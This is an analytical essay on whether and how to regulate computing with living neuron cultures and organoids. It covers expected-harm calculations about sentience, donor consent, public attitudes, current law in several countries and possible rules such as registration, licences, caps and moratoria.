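where *p* is the probability that the tissue is sentient, *n* is the number of subjects, *b* is how bad a year of use would be for each one, and *B* is the benefit that a year of restriction would lose.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 units, the most that DayOne has mentioned for Singapore, and each culture, if sentient, would be one subject. Customers pay about $15,600 a year to rent a CL1, and running it costs perhaps $7,400, which leaves about $8,000 per unit. Rounding this up to $10,000, to include what customers gain beyond the price they pay, gives a benefit of $10 million a year. Suppose also that society would pay $1 million to prevent one year of severe, continuous suffering. Both the $10 million and the $1 million are illustrations, and the second is a moral judgement expressed in money.

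| Probability of sentience | Expected harm per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100 million | Restrict |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | Even |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | Allow |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | Allow |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 | Allow |

For the flat culture, someone who accepts the usual scientific doubts might guess a probability of 1 in a million. The expected harm is then $1 per culture against a benefit of $10,000, so the guess could be a thousand times too low without changing the result. For the assembloid, one expert might say 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000. Neither would be unreasonable, given how much the theories differ, but only the first estimate supports restriction. The formula can't resolve this disagreement because the probability is one of its inputs.

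The calculation is more useful for comparing uses of the same tissue, because the unknown probability is the same for each. Suppose 100 assembloids could help to develop an epilepsy drug worth $100 million. Even if they were certain to suffer, the expected harm would only equal the benefit. If a thousand assembloids were instead used as computers to earn $10 million, the expected harm would equal the benefit at a 1 in 100 probability of suffering, so the medical use is easier to justify whatever the true probability is.

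The benefit of a computing use may also be smaller than its revenue. If a silicon chip could do the same job for an extra $100 a year, a restriction would cost society only $100 a year for each culture replaced, and the probability needed to justify the restriction would fall to 1 in 10,000. Drug researchers often have no such substitute.

The industry's size matters less than campaigners tend to assume. If every extra culture brings its own benefit, doubling the industry doubles both sides of the formula, so the result stays the same. A larger industry does make a wrong decision worse. It also makes restriction easier to justify if each additional culture is worth less to customers than the last.

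### Tiny probabilities and very large numbers

If each of a million cultures has a 1-in-a-million chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient cultures is one. But if the cultures are nearly identical, either almost all of them are sentient or almost none are. The likely outcome is then no suffering at all, with a very small chance of a million victims. A regulator who compares only expected numbers would treat this risk as equivalent to the certain suffering of one culture, and many people don't think it is.

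The method becomes less reliable when it includes industries that don't exist. With brain-like efficiency, 1 per cent of data centres' electricity could support about 3 trillion small cultures. Suppose each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being sentient, and that allowing today's 1,000 machines raises the probability of such an industry by 1 in a million. At $1 million for each year of suffering, the expected harm is $3 billion a year, or 300 times the benefit of the machines. If the increase is 1 in a billion instead, the expected harm is $3 million a year, which is less than the benefit, so the machines should stay. Nobody has evidence that could show which of these two probabilities is closer to the truth.

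Equally speculative stories support the opposite conclusion. A ban might delay a treatment for dementia, or move the work to digital minds that suffer more. Either possibility, however unlikely, makes the ban look disastrous if the imagined harm is large enough. A regulator who accepted such stories would end up choosing policies based on whichever imagined harm was largest.

Regulators could ignore probabilities of sentience below a cut-off. In work on AI, Sebo and Robert Long argue that a being deserves some moral consideration if it has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of being sentient. People already accept that small chances of serious harm matter, which is why they consider drunk driving wrong even though most drunk drivers get home safely. On this view, the assembloid would deserve some weight on either expert's estimate, and the flat culture would deserve none at 1 in a million. But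 deserving some weight is far from enough to justify a ban, and the cut-off is arbitrary, since it would include a culture with a 1-in-900 chance of sentience but exclude one with a 1-in-1,100 chance.

Birch instead excludes theories that have too little evidence behind them. This rules out the full version of integrated information theory, which implies that even a kidney organoid has some experience. Birch supports the approach with a persuasive comparison to organ donation. Someone could argue that a brain-dead donor's living tissue might still feel something, and then multiply that small chance by the number of donors. Courts don't take this idea seriously, which has allowed transplants to save many lives. For today's neuron cultures, requiring evidence is a better filter than a numerical cut-off, because experts can judge whether a theory has evidence but can't tell a one-in-a-million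 chance from a one-in-a-billion chance.

Birch's filter will sometimes miss a form of sentience that scientists later recognise, because every well-supported theory was once speculative. Regular reviews can correct such mistakes sooner, but they can't undo suffering that has already happened.

### Act now or wait?

Waiting is valuable if regulators will learn something before they have to decide. They might find out which assembloids companies want to build, or whether computing with neurons has any commercial future, but they may learn much less about sentience itself. A government that waits for a reliable test before lifting a halt, or for proof of sentience before acting, could wait forever.

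Acting late is harmful if the industry has become difficult to close. On the figures used above, halting 1,000 machines for three years would lose $30 million in benefits. If companies one day ran a million assembloids, and lobbying kept them running for ten years after strong evidence of suffering appeared, the loss would be far larger. Each assembloid would cause $1 million of suffering a year for a benefit of $10,000, so the total loss would be about $9.9 trillion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assembloids turn out to be sentient, a 1 in 10 chance that the industry grows this large, and a 1 in 10 chance that an early halt would prevent the delay. The expected loss from waiting is then $99 million, which exceeds the $30 million lost by halting, so the halt is justified. If any one of those chances is ten times smaller, the expected loss falls to about $10 million and it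 is better to wait.

Birch asks readers to imagine going back to the 1950s with the power to stop the breeding of very fast-growing chickens before farms depended on them. For AI, Birch proposes a "run-ahead principle", under which regulation should anticipate where a technology could credibly go as well as respond to the risks it poses today. But Birch suspects that Metzinger's moratorium goes further than necessary, partly because nobody can say which AI systems it should cover. That objection is weaker for biological computing, because a regulator can tell whether a machine contains living neurons, and often which brain regions they resemble.

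Regulators could act early without stopping current sales by requiring permission before anyone sold tissue with a thalamus, a midbrain or an artificial system for regulating arousal. Neither Cortical Labs nor FinalSpark advertises such a product, so the rule would have little effect on them now, and it would be in place before any company depended on selling one. Engineers might still produce a worrying tissue that had none of the listed features, so the list would need regular updates.

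A temporary halt to all sales is only partly reversible. A new culture takes about three months to grow, but a company is harder to replace. Cortical Labs has no other business, and its investors and skilled staff might not return after three years. Patients who needed a treatment during the halt would not get that time back either.

A temporary halt may also be hard to lift. Many countries forbid research on human embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Birch describes the British limit as a political compromise with a doubtful scientific rationale, and argues that a much later limit would be enough to prevent research on sentient embryos. The rule has survived because it also protects other values, such as respect for all human life. A halt on neural computing could attract supporters for similar reasons and outlast the concern about suffering that justified it. Lawmakers could reduce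 this risk by making the halt expire on a set date unless they vote to renew it.

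## Are there reasons for restriction even if the tissue feels nothing?

Even if the tissue feels nothing, there are objections to computing with human neurons: the people who donated the cells may not have agreed to this use, selling human brain cells may be degrading, and armies may use the technology to do harm. The objection about donors is the strongest, and companies could largely meet it by asking donors for consent. The other two are better reasons to limit particular uses than to halt the work.

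### What did the donors agree to?

People who give blood or skin to a biobank, which stores samples and distributes them to researchers, often give broad consent, meaning they agree to future uses that nobody has specified yet. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that the use of donated cells for computing would have been hard to anticipate even a few years ago. Nita Farahany, a law and ethics expert at Duke University, adds in The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* that an academic project may later find a commercial use. Neurons grown from cells donated for dementia research could therefore end up in a rented computer.

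Open Access Government's *The ethical and legal challenges of cell donation for brain organoid research* (2024) says that some donors may find it unacceptable to connect their cells to a computer to play a video game. Using their cells this way would wrong those donors even if the cells felt nothing.

Cortical Labs uses donated blood, but some of its customers and partners grow their own cells, so responsibility for consent depends on who supplies the cells. FinalSpark's staff describe a process for producing organoids quickly in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024). It is less clear what either company's donors were told about computing.

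A company can already buy human neurons from a catalogue without dealing with donors. FUJIFILM Cellular Dynamics' *Biosafety Documentation* (2023) for one type of neuron identifies the source as donor 01279, an apparently healthy white man in his fifties who gave blood. The buyer has to rely on whatever the donor agreed to with the supplier.

### Would donors refuse?

The best figures come from *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* (Kataoka, Koike and Sawai, 2025), an online survey of 326 people in Japan in December 2022. About nine in ten had never heard of brain organoids, so the researchers explained them first. They then asked whether people would donate cells to an institution that decided for itself how to use them and might turn them into brain organoids. Only 15 per cent said yes, 36 per cent said no, 37 per cent said it depended, and the rest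 didn't know.

Of the people who refused, 74 gave reasons. The most common, which 34 mentioned, was that they wanted to know about the research. Twenty-two disliked not knowing what would happen to their cells, and 19 didn't want to leave the decision to researchers. Only seven said they distrusted the researchers or the institution.

The 36 per cent figure doesn't show how many people object to organoids in particular. The survey had no comparison group that answered the same question without hearing about organoids. Kataoka and colleagues also cite another Japanese survey in which only 24 per cent preferred broad consent for biobanks in general. Many of those who refused might therefore have done so whatever the research was. The question was also hypothetical, and university graduates and people in their forties were overrepresented.

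About 68 per cent would give cells to help develop treatments for brain diseases, but only 42 per cent would do so for basic research. Computing wasn't one of the purposes listed, but if support falls this much for research into how the brain works, it would probably fall further for a company selling processing power.

Other studies have found different levels of support for broad consent. All 67 people interviewed in one American study accepted it for medical research, but they had all donated cells for organoid research or were guardians of someone who had. In workshops in Italy, Greece and Denmark, only seven of 51 participants supported it without restrictions.

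### Other kinds of consent

Under tiered consent, donors choose from a list of uses. They could allow medical research, for example, but not commercial computing. Under dynamic consent, the biobank stays in touch, and donors can change their choices as new uses appear. The Nuffield Council notes that staying in touch takes money and staff time, and that some donors would rather not hear from a biobank again.

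*Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes*, a review by Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), describes a less burdensome option called consent for governance, in which donors approve the rules and the oversight body, which then decides on individual projects. This doesn't help people who want to know about each project, so the review suggests adding short, plain explanations at important decision points.

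A company can respect a donor's limits on the use of their cells only if it knows what its customers are doing. FinalSpark doesn't ask customers what they are doing, so it couldn't enforce a donor's refusal to take part in, say, weapons research.

The simplest solution for a computing firm may be specific consent, in which donors agree to a stated use. This is expensive for a biobank with thousands of donors and many projects, but a computing firm needs very few donors because one blood sample can supply neurons indefinitely. In the Japanese survey, 12 per cent of respondents were willing to donate for brain organoid research without conditions. A firm could tell volunteers that it would sell their neurons as computing equipment, and it would need only one to agree. The same rule would be harder for medical researchers to follow, because they need cells from patients with particular diseases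 and from varied populations.

The need for consent is therefore a good reason to require donors' explicit permission to use their cells for computing, and to stop using older cell lines this way if nobody can find the donors and ask. It gives little reason to close a company whose donors knew what they were agreeing to.

Two problems with donor consent would remain. The first is withdrawal. Ishida and colleagues ask whether donors should be able to withdraw cells that have already become a cell line. A company could stop making new cultures, and the existing ones would die within months, but it would struggle to recover cells it had sold to others. The second is that nobody can tell a donor with certainty what the tissue may become. *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* argues that uncertainty about consciousness makes both broad and project-specific consent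 difficult. A consent form can explain this uncertainty, but a donor's agreement doesn't make it acceptable to create something that suffers.

The Stanford law professor Hank Greely worries that many donors could come to object to how scientists use their cells, though he says in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) that there is no "great groundswell" of objections so far. He thinks controversial research needs "something more than just a blanket consent". He also wants scientists to avoid surprising the public the way the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep did. After Dolly, governments began banning human cloning long before anyone had cloned a human embryo.

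### Is it degrading to sell human neurons?

Kant distinguished things that have a price, which something of equal value can replace, from things that have dignity, which nothing can replace. He thought people have dignity because they can reason about how they ought to act. A culture of neurons can't do this, so by his argument, having human cells isn't enough to give it dignity. But a company that deceives a donor to get the cells treats the donor merely as a means.

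A more promising argument compares neural tissue to a dead body. A corpse feels nothing and can't reason, yet most people think it deserves respect. Medical students may dissect it but not play games with it. Similarly, someone could accept using human neurons in drug research but object to using them to play Doom. The analogy is imperfect, because a corpse was once a person, whereas neurons grown from blood cells were never part of anyone's brain.

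An objection to selling human neurons would also cover the ones laboratories buy from catalogues. Critics who want to exempt medicine have to object to the purpose of the sale instead. They could support a ban on frivolous uses, but they would still have to explain why a serious computing task, such as controlling an artificial limb, is degrading.

An article on the Oxford Uehiro blog imagines a phone that performs better because its chip contains human neurons. A version on Ethical Psychology asks whether a company could use tissue from a dead genius such as Einstein to make a limited-edition phone. Neurons grown from Einstein's cells would carry his genes but none of his knowledge, so the company would mostly be selling his name. A rule against using donors' identities to market neurons would prevent this without affecting other sales.

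The article also discusses whether donors should share the profits, citing Henrietta Lacks. Her doctors took cancer cells from her in 1951 without her knowledge, and companies later earned large sums from products that relied on them. Her estate reached a confidential settlement with one of these companies, Thermo Fisher, in 2023. Ishida and colleagues note that some consent forms rule out any future claim by the donor. If the unfairness is in who gets the money, the remedy is to pay donors, but larger payments would make donation look more like selling body parts, which critics dislike.

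### Could it make people callous?

Kant thought that animals had no moral status of their own but that people should still not abuse them, because cruelty to animals could make people cruel to one another. Ishida and colleagues describe how someone might extend this argument to organoids. Mistreating brain-like tissue, or appearing to, might weaken people's moral sensitivity even if the tissue felt nothing.

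This is a prediction about human psychology, and the working group gives no evidence for it. It is also less plausible for neurons than for animals. A person who beats a dog has to ignore its cries, and may get used to ignoring them. A customer of Cortical Labs writes code and receives a list of spikes, so there are no signs of distress to ignore.

The risk may be greater for the people who build the systems, because engineers who spend years treating neural tissue as a computer part may be slow to notice when a more complex version deserves different treatment. Independent reviewers and staff training could help. A halt would prevent such a habit from forming, but nobody has yet shown that engineers develop one.

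### Weapons and other harmful uses

Computing with living neurons already has a link to defence. In New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, the interviewer brought up military funding that Monash University had announced for DishBrain's development. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs confirmed that the company was working with Monash but didn't discuss the funding. Cortical Labs' chief executive has also named drones as a possible use.

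Today's neuron cultures would be of little use in weapons because they are far too slow to steer a drone. An army that couldn't use neurons would use silicon, so a ban on neural computing would hardly reduce the number of armed drones. People who object to autonomous weapons have reason to restrict all of them, whatever their processors are made of.

Toxicity testing is a more realistic concern. Ishida and colleagues warn that it could lead to harmful or even military uses. A test that shows which chemicals damage human neurons can help a drug company avoid them, but it could also help someone choose a poison. Such a test doesn't require a computer made of neurons, since ordinary cultures would work. Suppliers could reduce the risk by checking who their customers are and what they want to test.

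The working group also asks who would be responsible if an organoid connected to a machine caused harm. Since nobody can read a living network's connections, investigators might never find out why it failed. That is a good reason to keep neurons out of weapons, vehicles and medical devices until someone can show they are reliable.

Cortical Labs seems reluctant to judge its customers' ideas. Kagan told New Atlas that people had asked whether the neurons could play music, test for epilepsy or mine Bitcoin. He said the company gives some requests more support than others but wants to make the technology available even for ideas it considers "a bit out there". A rule requiring customers to declare their purpose would help protect donors and let a supplier refuse dangerous work.

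### What the public thinks

Inarimori and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of attitudes to brain organoid research and found broad support with reservations. The table shows some of the larger surveys and one small study of attitudes to commercial use.

| People asked | Where | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2,095 members of the public, plus 35 interviews | United States | Most supported the research |
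| 964 members of the public | United States | Opposition was linked to conservative views and religiosity |
| 357 members of the public | Britain, the United States and elsewhere | The possibility of pain or sight affected moral judgements |
| 326 members of the public | Japan | Commercialisation worried people more than consciousness |
| 184 organoid researchers | China | They preferred consent for governance to broad consent |
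| 19 patients with neurological disorders | Netherlands | They accepted commercial involvement but feared excessive profit |

In the largest study, reported in John Evans's book *Disembodied Brains* (2024), support depended on people's views of nature but not on how conscious they were told to assume the organoids were. Some participants also felt that a metaphysical connection remained between an organoid and its donor, according to the Nuffield Council. Donors who feel this way may see renting out the tissue as like renting out part of themselves.

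The possibility of pain did affect people's judgements in the study of 357 people, which seems to contradict Evans, but the two studies asked different questions. Such scenarios are also hard to follow. About a quarter of participants in the smaller study failed the comprehension checks, and the researchers excluded them.

Most of the 13 studies used interviews, workshops or focus groups with small numbers of people, and the research is concentrated in Europe, East Asia and the United States. Two of the studies used the same 326 Japanese respondents. The review reports no findings about renting neurons as computers. People who support organoids for medicine may not support them in data centres, especially since commercialisation is one of their main worries. These studies therefore can't show whether the public would want a halt.

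Some fears have no scientific basis, such as the idea that organoids could be used to transfer thoughts. Inarimori and colleagues would answer these with better communication, not regulation. But Kataoka and colleagues argue that researchers should respect even unfounded objections when asking people to donate cells. The two positions are compatible, because a person may refuse to donate for any reason but needs a well-founded one to stop others from donating.

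No study has yet focused on what the British public thinks of neural organoids, and the Nuffield Council wants researchers to study this. They could ask people about computing separately from medicine. In October 2026, the Council's *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* announced an alliance to write guidance for organoid research in Britain.

### What if the neurons came from mice?

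A company could avoid the problem of donor consent by using mouse neurons. This would also remove the objections to selling human tissue and the question of who should share the profits. DishBrain worked with both mouse and human neurons, although New Atlas reports that the human cells learned faster.

If the company used mouse neurons instead of human ones, the concerns about weapons and unreliable machines would remain, because they depend on what the system does. The argument about character, which Kant first made about animals, would also remain. Most importantly, the switch would not reduce the risk of suffering. The main theories tie consciousness to how tissue is organised, and none implies that a culture can suffer only if its cells are human. If the company took neurons from mouse embryos instead of growing them from stem cells, it would also have to kill animals.

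A halt that covered only human neurons could push companies towards mouse neurons without preventing any suffering. Lawmakers who wanted to prevent suffering would have to cover neurons of every species, and deal with donors' consent in a separate rule for human cells.

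## What does the law cover today, and what would strict regulation require?

No country appears to have a law written for computing with living neurons. Laws on biological research mostly protect study participants, tissue donors, human embryos and laboratory animals, and a neuron grown from a reprogrammed blood cell is none of these. Ishida and colleagues point out that much would depend on an organoid's legal category. If a court treated it as a human subject, human rights law would restrict much of what a laboratory could do with it, while classing it as human tissue would instead bring it under the rules on donation and research use.

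### Britain regulates the donation but not the neurons

The Human Tissue Act 2004 followed scandals in which hospitals had kept organs without proper consent. It covers the storage and use of material that contains human cells but explicitly excludes material created outside the body. The Human Tissue Authority can therefore license the place that stores a donor's cells, but its powers end once a laboratory has turned those cells into a stem cell line. Parliament could hardly have foreseen this problem, because researchers first reprogrammed human cells into stem cells in 2007.

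Similarly, the fertility regulator's legal powers over cells from an embryo end when a laboratory breaks up the embryo to make stem cells. A committee at the UK Stem Cell Bank then reviews research on those cells, though the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that compliance is voluntary. Researchers don't have to deposit reprogrammed cells with the bank, and its committee doesn't oversee them. The committee would therefore review research on an organoid made from embryonic stem cells but not on one made from reprogrammed cells, even if the two were alike in every respect relevant to sentience.

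A British scientist who transplants a human organoid into a rat needs a personal licence, a project licence and a licensed building, because the law protects the rat. Connecting the same organoid to a computer requires none of these. The organoid's maker may also be able to patent it, since British rules allow patents on inventions made from reprogrammed cells if they meet the usual tests.

### The United States, Germany and China

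American federal rules mostly concern embryos and federal money. Congress restricts federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, and scientists with National Institutes of Health grants have to satisfy several committees at their institutions. Organoids made from reprogrammed cells are largely unregulated at the federal level. A privately funded company in a permissive state can do work that federal agencies wouldn't pay for.

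Germany has some of the strictest rules on embryos, but they don't apply to reprogrammed cells either. Creating an embryo for research is a crime there. Researchers may import embryonic stem cells only from lines made before May 2007, and a federal institute must approve each project. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, considers the existing rules adequate for organoids grown in dishes but wants continued monitoring.

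China comes closest to having rules for this tissue. In April 2025 a national ethics committee there issued what the Nuffield Council believes are the first guidelines to focus on organoids. Under the guidelines, laboratories should set up specialised ethics committees, ask donors for consent again when research changes in unexpected ways, and watch for signs of consciousness by recording the tissue's electrical activity and checking other biological markers.

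Ishida and colleagues write that the Chinese guidelines include "complexity caps", while the Nuffield Council, relying on an English commentary, reports that they set no numerical thresholds. Both descriptions could be correct if the guidelines tell laboratories to limit complexity without giving a number. Laboratories and inspectors would then have no way of knowing when the limit had been reached.

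### Australia and Singapore

The largest known collection of CL1s is in Melbourne, and Australia is rewriting its tissue laws. The law firm MinterEllison, in *Human tissue laws in Australia*, explains that state and territory Acts have diverged since a 1977 model law and that some parts are outdated. It expects the reform to bring tighter oversight, clearer bans on trading tissue and new duties for people who import it.

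The reform may still not cover neural computing. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Review of Human Tissue Laws* (2025) requires the commission to consider "contemporary and emerging technologies", but mostly concerns donation, transplants and anatomy schools. The Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences, in its submissions, also titled *Review of Human Tissue Laws*, noted that the terms of reference focus on clinical and educational uses, and urged the commission to consider research too. Renting out neurons as computers is even further from transplants than research is. The government had until 25 November 2026 to present the review's final report to Parliament. The commission still listed the review as a current inquiry on 17 November, when its surrogacy report, *Enhancing Responsible Access* (2026), came out.

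Singapore's broader law, the *Human Biomedical Research Act 2015*, regulates research and tissue banks and bans commercial trading of human tissue. The *Human Biomedical Research Bill* included powers to enter and search premises, stop research or tissue banking immediately, and ban a person from doing either. Under the *Human Biomedical Research (Restricted Research) Regulations 2017*, some sensitive work also needs approval before it starts.

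Whether these rules would stop a biological data centre depends on definitions. The ban on trading applies only if neurons grown from a stem cell line still count as human tissue and renting time on them counts as trade. The powers to stop research apply only if a customer's program counts as human biomedical research. A program that tests an epilepsy drug probably would, but one that controls a robot might not. DayOne says its expansion to as many as 1,000 units depends on regulatory approvals, though it isn't clear which ones. The Singapore government's independent Bioethics Advisory Committee published *Neuroscience Research* in 2021, before the CL1 was on the market.

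No parliament seems to have considered a bill on computing with cultured neurons in 2026, and no regulator is known to have acted against a seller. The closest proposals concern data from people's own brains. *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Johnson, 2026) describes how companies, unions and lawmakers in California are disputing what employers and others may do with brain-sensor data. Those proposals protect people who wear the sensors, not cultured neurons.

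### Why review reaches a professor but not a cloud customer

At an American university, one committee reviews research proposals to protect human participants and another reviews them to protect animals. Some universities have a third committee for stem cell research. The system works reasonably well because a professor's employer can stop the work, a funder can withhold money and a journal can reject the paper.

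Many of these committees follow guidelines from the International Society for Stem Cell Research. The 2021 edition sorts research into levels, from work that scientists need only report to work they shouldn't do. According to the Asilomar Conference, scientists need only report work on organoids that stay in a dish, however complex. The society's 2025 update advises researchers to be aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids mature or as laboratories join several into an assembloid. So a university could build an assembloid with many brain regions and connect it to cameras, and the guidelines wouldn't require a review.

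A customer of Cortical Cloud may not have to file a report. Anyone who can write code and pay $300 a week can stimulate a living culture without an employer, a grant or any plan to publish. The Doom demonstration, for example, had no paper, so no journal editor could ask about ethical review.

Cortical Labs reportedly wants buyers of its machines to obtain ethical approval, but a small software firm may have no committee to ask. The Nuffield Council says that private companies are doing more organoid research and may lack established review. The company that hosts the cultures is therefore a better target for regulation than its customers. It knows what tissue it has, and it can limit the strength of the pulses users send and switch off their accounts.

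### What the expert bodies want

In November 2025, Sergiu Pașca and other neuroscientists, ethicists and lawyers called in the journal *Science* for a "continuing international process to watch, and to guide" the field. They want guidance that can change as quickly as the research, and central monitoring because laboratories in different countries often work together. Lius also reports, in *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*, that it has been hard to keep guidelines up to date.

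Participants at the Asilomar meeting that month tried to design such a process. Seven working groups produced different designs and settled on none. They couldn't decide whether to create a new organisation or use an existing one, or who it should answer to. They generally preferred guidance to binding rules, and one group wanted oversight to be "simple, light touch, not bureaucratic". Some participants thought the new body should be ready to recommend regulation if guidance failed, but shouldn't be a regulator.

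The most useful idea for neural computing was a set of review triggers, which are combinations of size, complexity and function that would make ethical review compulsory for work that laboratories now need only report. The conference's report leaves the choice of thresholds to a separate academic discussion so that it doesn't delay the first guidelines, which would cover animal welfare, donors' consent, misuse, publicity and medical treatments. The first draft of those guidelines is supposed to take two to three years, so the triggers could take even longer.

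Guidance also needs someone to enforce it. The working groups suggested that journals could require proof of review, funders could attach conditions to grants, and professional societies could expect members to comply. These measures would have little effect on a company funded by investment and sales.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics made nine recommendations in May 2026. It asked regulators, funders, tissue banks and journals to form an alliance and write joint guidance that would suit companies as well as universities. The guidance should define sentience and list features of tissue that may indicate it. A laboratory that found one of these features would face closer ethical scrutiny but wouldn't automatically have to stop.

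The Council also wants every British institution that works with neural organoids, including companies, to log its projects. It says tissue banks should refuse to send cells abroad for uses that British law or ethical standards wouldn't allow. It wants the government to start designing ways to regulate new biotechnologies by law, so that it can act quickly if needed.

The Council calls legislation "premature" mainly because present organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience. That is a good reason not to give today's tissue legal protection, but a weaker answer to the campaigners, who are worried about a future industry. The Council partly recognises this timing problem, warning that law reform is slow, that waiting can lead to "knee-jerk" legislation, and that a law for one technology may soon be obsolete.

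Parliament could reconcile these concerns by passing a short law now that restricts nothing but lets ministers add types of tissue to a regulated list later. Ministers would then need only a new regulation, not a new Act. Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids*, a commentary on the recommendations, also argues for anticipatory regulation.

### Six rules and three cases

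The table applies six possible rules, from lightest to heaviest, to three cases. The assembloid is hypothetical, with several brain regions, a camera and touch sensors.

| Rule | A CL1 sold today | A data centre with 1,000 CL1s | The assembloid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Seller reports the sale | Operator reports its cultures | Laboratory reports regions and inputs |
| Review above a trigger | Probably no review | No review, unless the total counts | Review before work starts |
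| Licence | Seller needs one | Operator needs one | Maker needs one, with strict conditions |
| Cap on complexity | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Commercial moratorium | No sales for computing | Closes, or serves only approved research | University research continues |
| Full ban | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Registration would be a small burden on companies. An operator could report every few months how many cultures it keeps, which species and brain regions the cells represent, and how it connects them to computers. Operators should register types of culture rather than individual cultures, because a data centre that replaced its 1,000 cultures twice a year would otherwise have to file 2,000 entries. Registration would provide basic information that nobody has now. One Asilomar working group complained that "we don't know how much neural organoid research is being done".

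Britain has no obvious body to run a national register. The Nuffield Council explains that without new legislation, nobody could make laboratories submit data, and an organisation would have to volunteer to run the register and find the funding. Companies with something worrying to report would be the most likely to stay out, so even a register, the lightest form of regulation, would probably need a law to cover companies.

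A review system has to fit how people use cloud services. A university committee can read a protocol before an experiment starts, but a programmer may change the code 50 times in an afternoon. Regulators could instead review each type of culture once, along with the range of signals that customers are allowed to send it, much as governments approve a model of car rather than inspecting every journey. The company hosting the cultures would need a new review only if it added a brain region, a new kind of feedback or a much larger culture.

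Licensing goes further because a company would need permission even for tissue that nobody finds worrying. Britain requires separate licences for the person, project and place involved in an animal experiment, which would be excessive for a flat culture sorting images. A single licence for the host would be more suitable. It could require the host to record customers' purposes, allow inspections, and tell the regulator whenever a culture showed unexpected activity. A data centre with 1,000 machines could easily afford this, but a university with one CL1 might not be able to, so a sensible law would exempt small users of simple tissue.

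### Why a cap is hard to set

Suppose a law limited each culture to a million neurons. Every CL1 would be legal, since the highest neuron count given for one is about 800,000. The data centre would also be legal, despite holding up to 800 million neurons, because each culture would be under the limit. An assembloid of four organoids with one to two million neurons each would be illegal, because it would have four to eight million.

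But its makers could shrink each organoid to 200,000 neurons, which would put the assembloid under the limit with the same regions and sensory input. An ordinary organoid with two million neurons would be illegal, even if a hospital needed it to test a drug. A limit on the total number of neurons at one site would cover the data centre, but it would affect many simple cultures and miss a single sophisticated one.

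A cap on structure would work better. A law could forbid joining cortical tissue to a thalamus and supplying it with sensory signals, whatever its size. This would cover the imagined assembloid, but it might also cover Stanford's model of the pain pathway. Lawmakers who wanted that research to continue would have to let a regulator grant exceptions, and the cap would then work much like a licence.

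### What counts as selling neurons?

A commercial moratorium would have to cover paid access to neurons and their use inside a business, as well as their sale. In the newest installation, in Singapore, the university grows the cells, DayOne provides money and infrastructure, and Cortical Labs provides the machines. A law that banned only the sale of neurons might not apply to any of them. It might also miss customers who buy a CL1 and grow their own cells.

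Strict regulation would also have to define "computing". If the law covered any living neurons connected to electronics, it would include patients with brain implants. Limiting it to neurons outside a body would exclude the patients but still include the electrode arrays that neuroscientists use to record from cells. A full ban with that wording would end much research unrelated to computing, including tests of whether chemicals damage neurons.

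It is more useful to ask whether the customer would accept the same output from a silicon chip. A firm that wants to sort images would accept it, so the firm is using the neurons as a computer. A scientist studying how a drug affects learning in human neurons, or how a culture adapts when trained on Pong, would not, because a chip couldn't provide the answer.

The test has exceptions. Someone who pays to watch neurons play Doom wouldn't accept a chip either, since the neurons are the attraction, so lawmakers would have to decide separately about entertainment and advertising. A company might also describe an ordinary computing job as research, so an inspector would need to check how the customer used the results. Even so, a test based on purpose would protect drug research far better than one based on equipment.

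### Could anyone enforce it?

Human neurons are much easier to obtain than human embryos. Embryos for research usually come from fertility clinics, which governments already license, and eggs are scarce. Neurons can be grown from cells in a blood sample or bought from a supplier, and thousands of laboratories have the incubators and skills to keep them alive. A regulator would have little chance of finding ten cultures in a private laboratory.

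A thousand machines would be much harder to hide than a few. If each culture needs about ten minutes of care a day, 1,000 machines need 167 hours of work a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. They also need a steady supply of cells, fluid and electrode chips, and a company that sells access to them has to advertise. Enforcement would therefore work best against a large industry, which the campaigners fear most, and worst against a small group doing something unusual.

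Regulators could also act through suppliers. Cell banks and makers of electrode arrays could ask buyers what they plan to do and refuse orders from unlicensed computing firms. The Nuffield Council's advice on sending tissue to laboratories abroad follows the same idea. But a company with its own cell line no longer needs a cell bank, so these checks would be better at preventing new firms than controlling existing ones.

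Neural computing can move abroad more easily than most laboratory work because customers don't need to be near the cells. Researchers in Dresden trained a culture in Melbourne to sort images of digits, and a ban on CL1s located in Germany would not have affected that experiment. Ishida and colleagues warn that differences in rules between countries already encourage people to choose more permissive places.

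A country could respond by banning its companies and residents from renting neurons abroad. Large firms would probably obey, since they are audited and have reputations to protect, but hobbyists might not. If several rich countries passed such a ban, a company that moved to escape regulation would lose many of its best customers. Scientists would also lose access unless the law let them use approved providers abroad.

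### Embryos and clones

The rule against growing human embryos for more than 14 days is the best-known limit of this kind. A British committee proposed it in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. It has been easy to enforce because an inspector can count the days and one authority licenses the laboratories. It also stopped very little research for decades, because nobody managed to keep human embryos alive in a dish for close to 14 days until 2016.

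Scientists accept a limit more readily before they are able to reach it, which is an argument for setting limits on brain-like tissue early. But these limits couldn't be based on age, as the 14-day rule for human embryos is, because age doesn't indicate how far neural tissue has developed. A five-year-old organoid may still resemble part of a fetal brain. Regulators would need to rely on structure and function, which are harder for an inspector to check than age.

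The 14-day rule has also been questioned now that scientists can grow human embryos for that long. In 2021 the stem cell society removed longer experiments from its list of forbidden work and said that reviewers could consider them case by case. Scientists have also made models of embryos from stem cells, which may fall outside the legal definition of an embryo. The Nuffield Council has warned that an alarming development with these models could provoke a hasty decision to regulate them as embryos.

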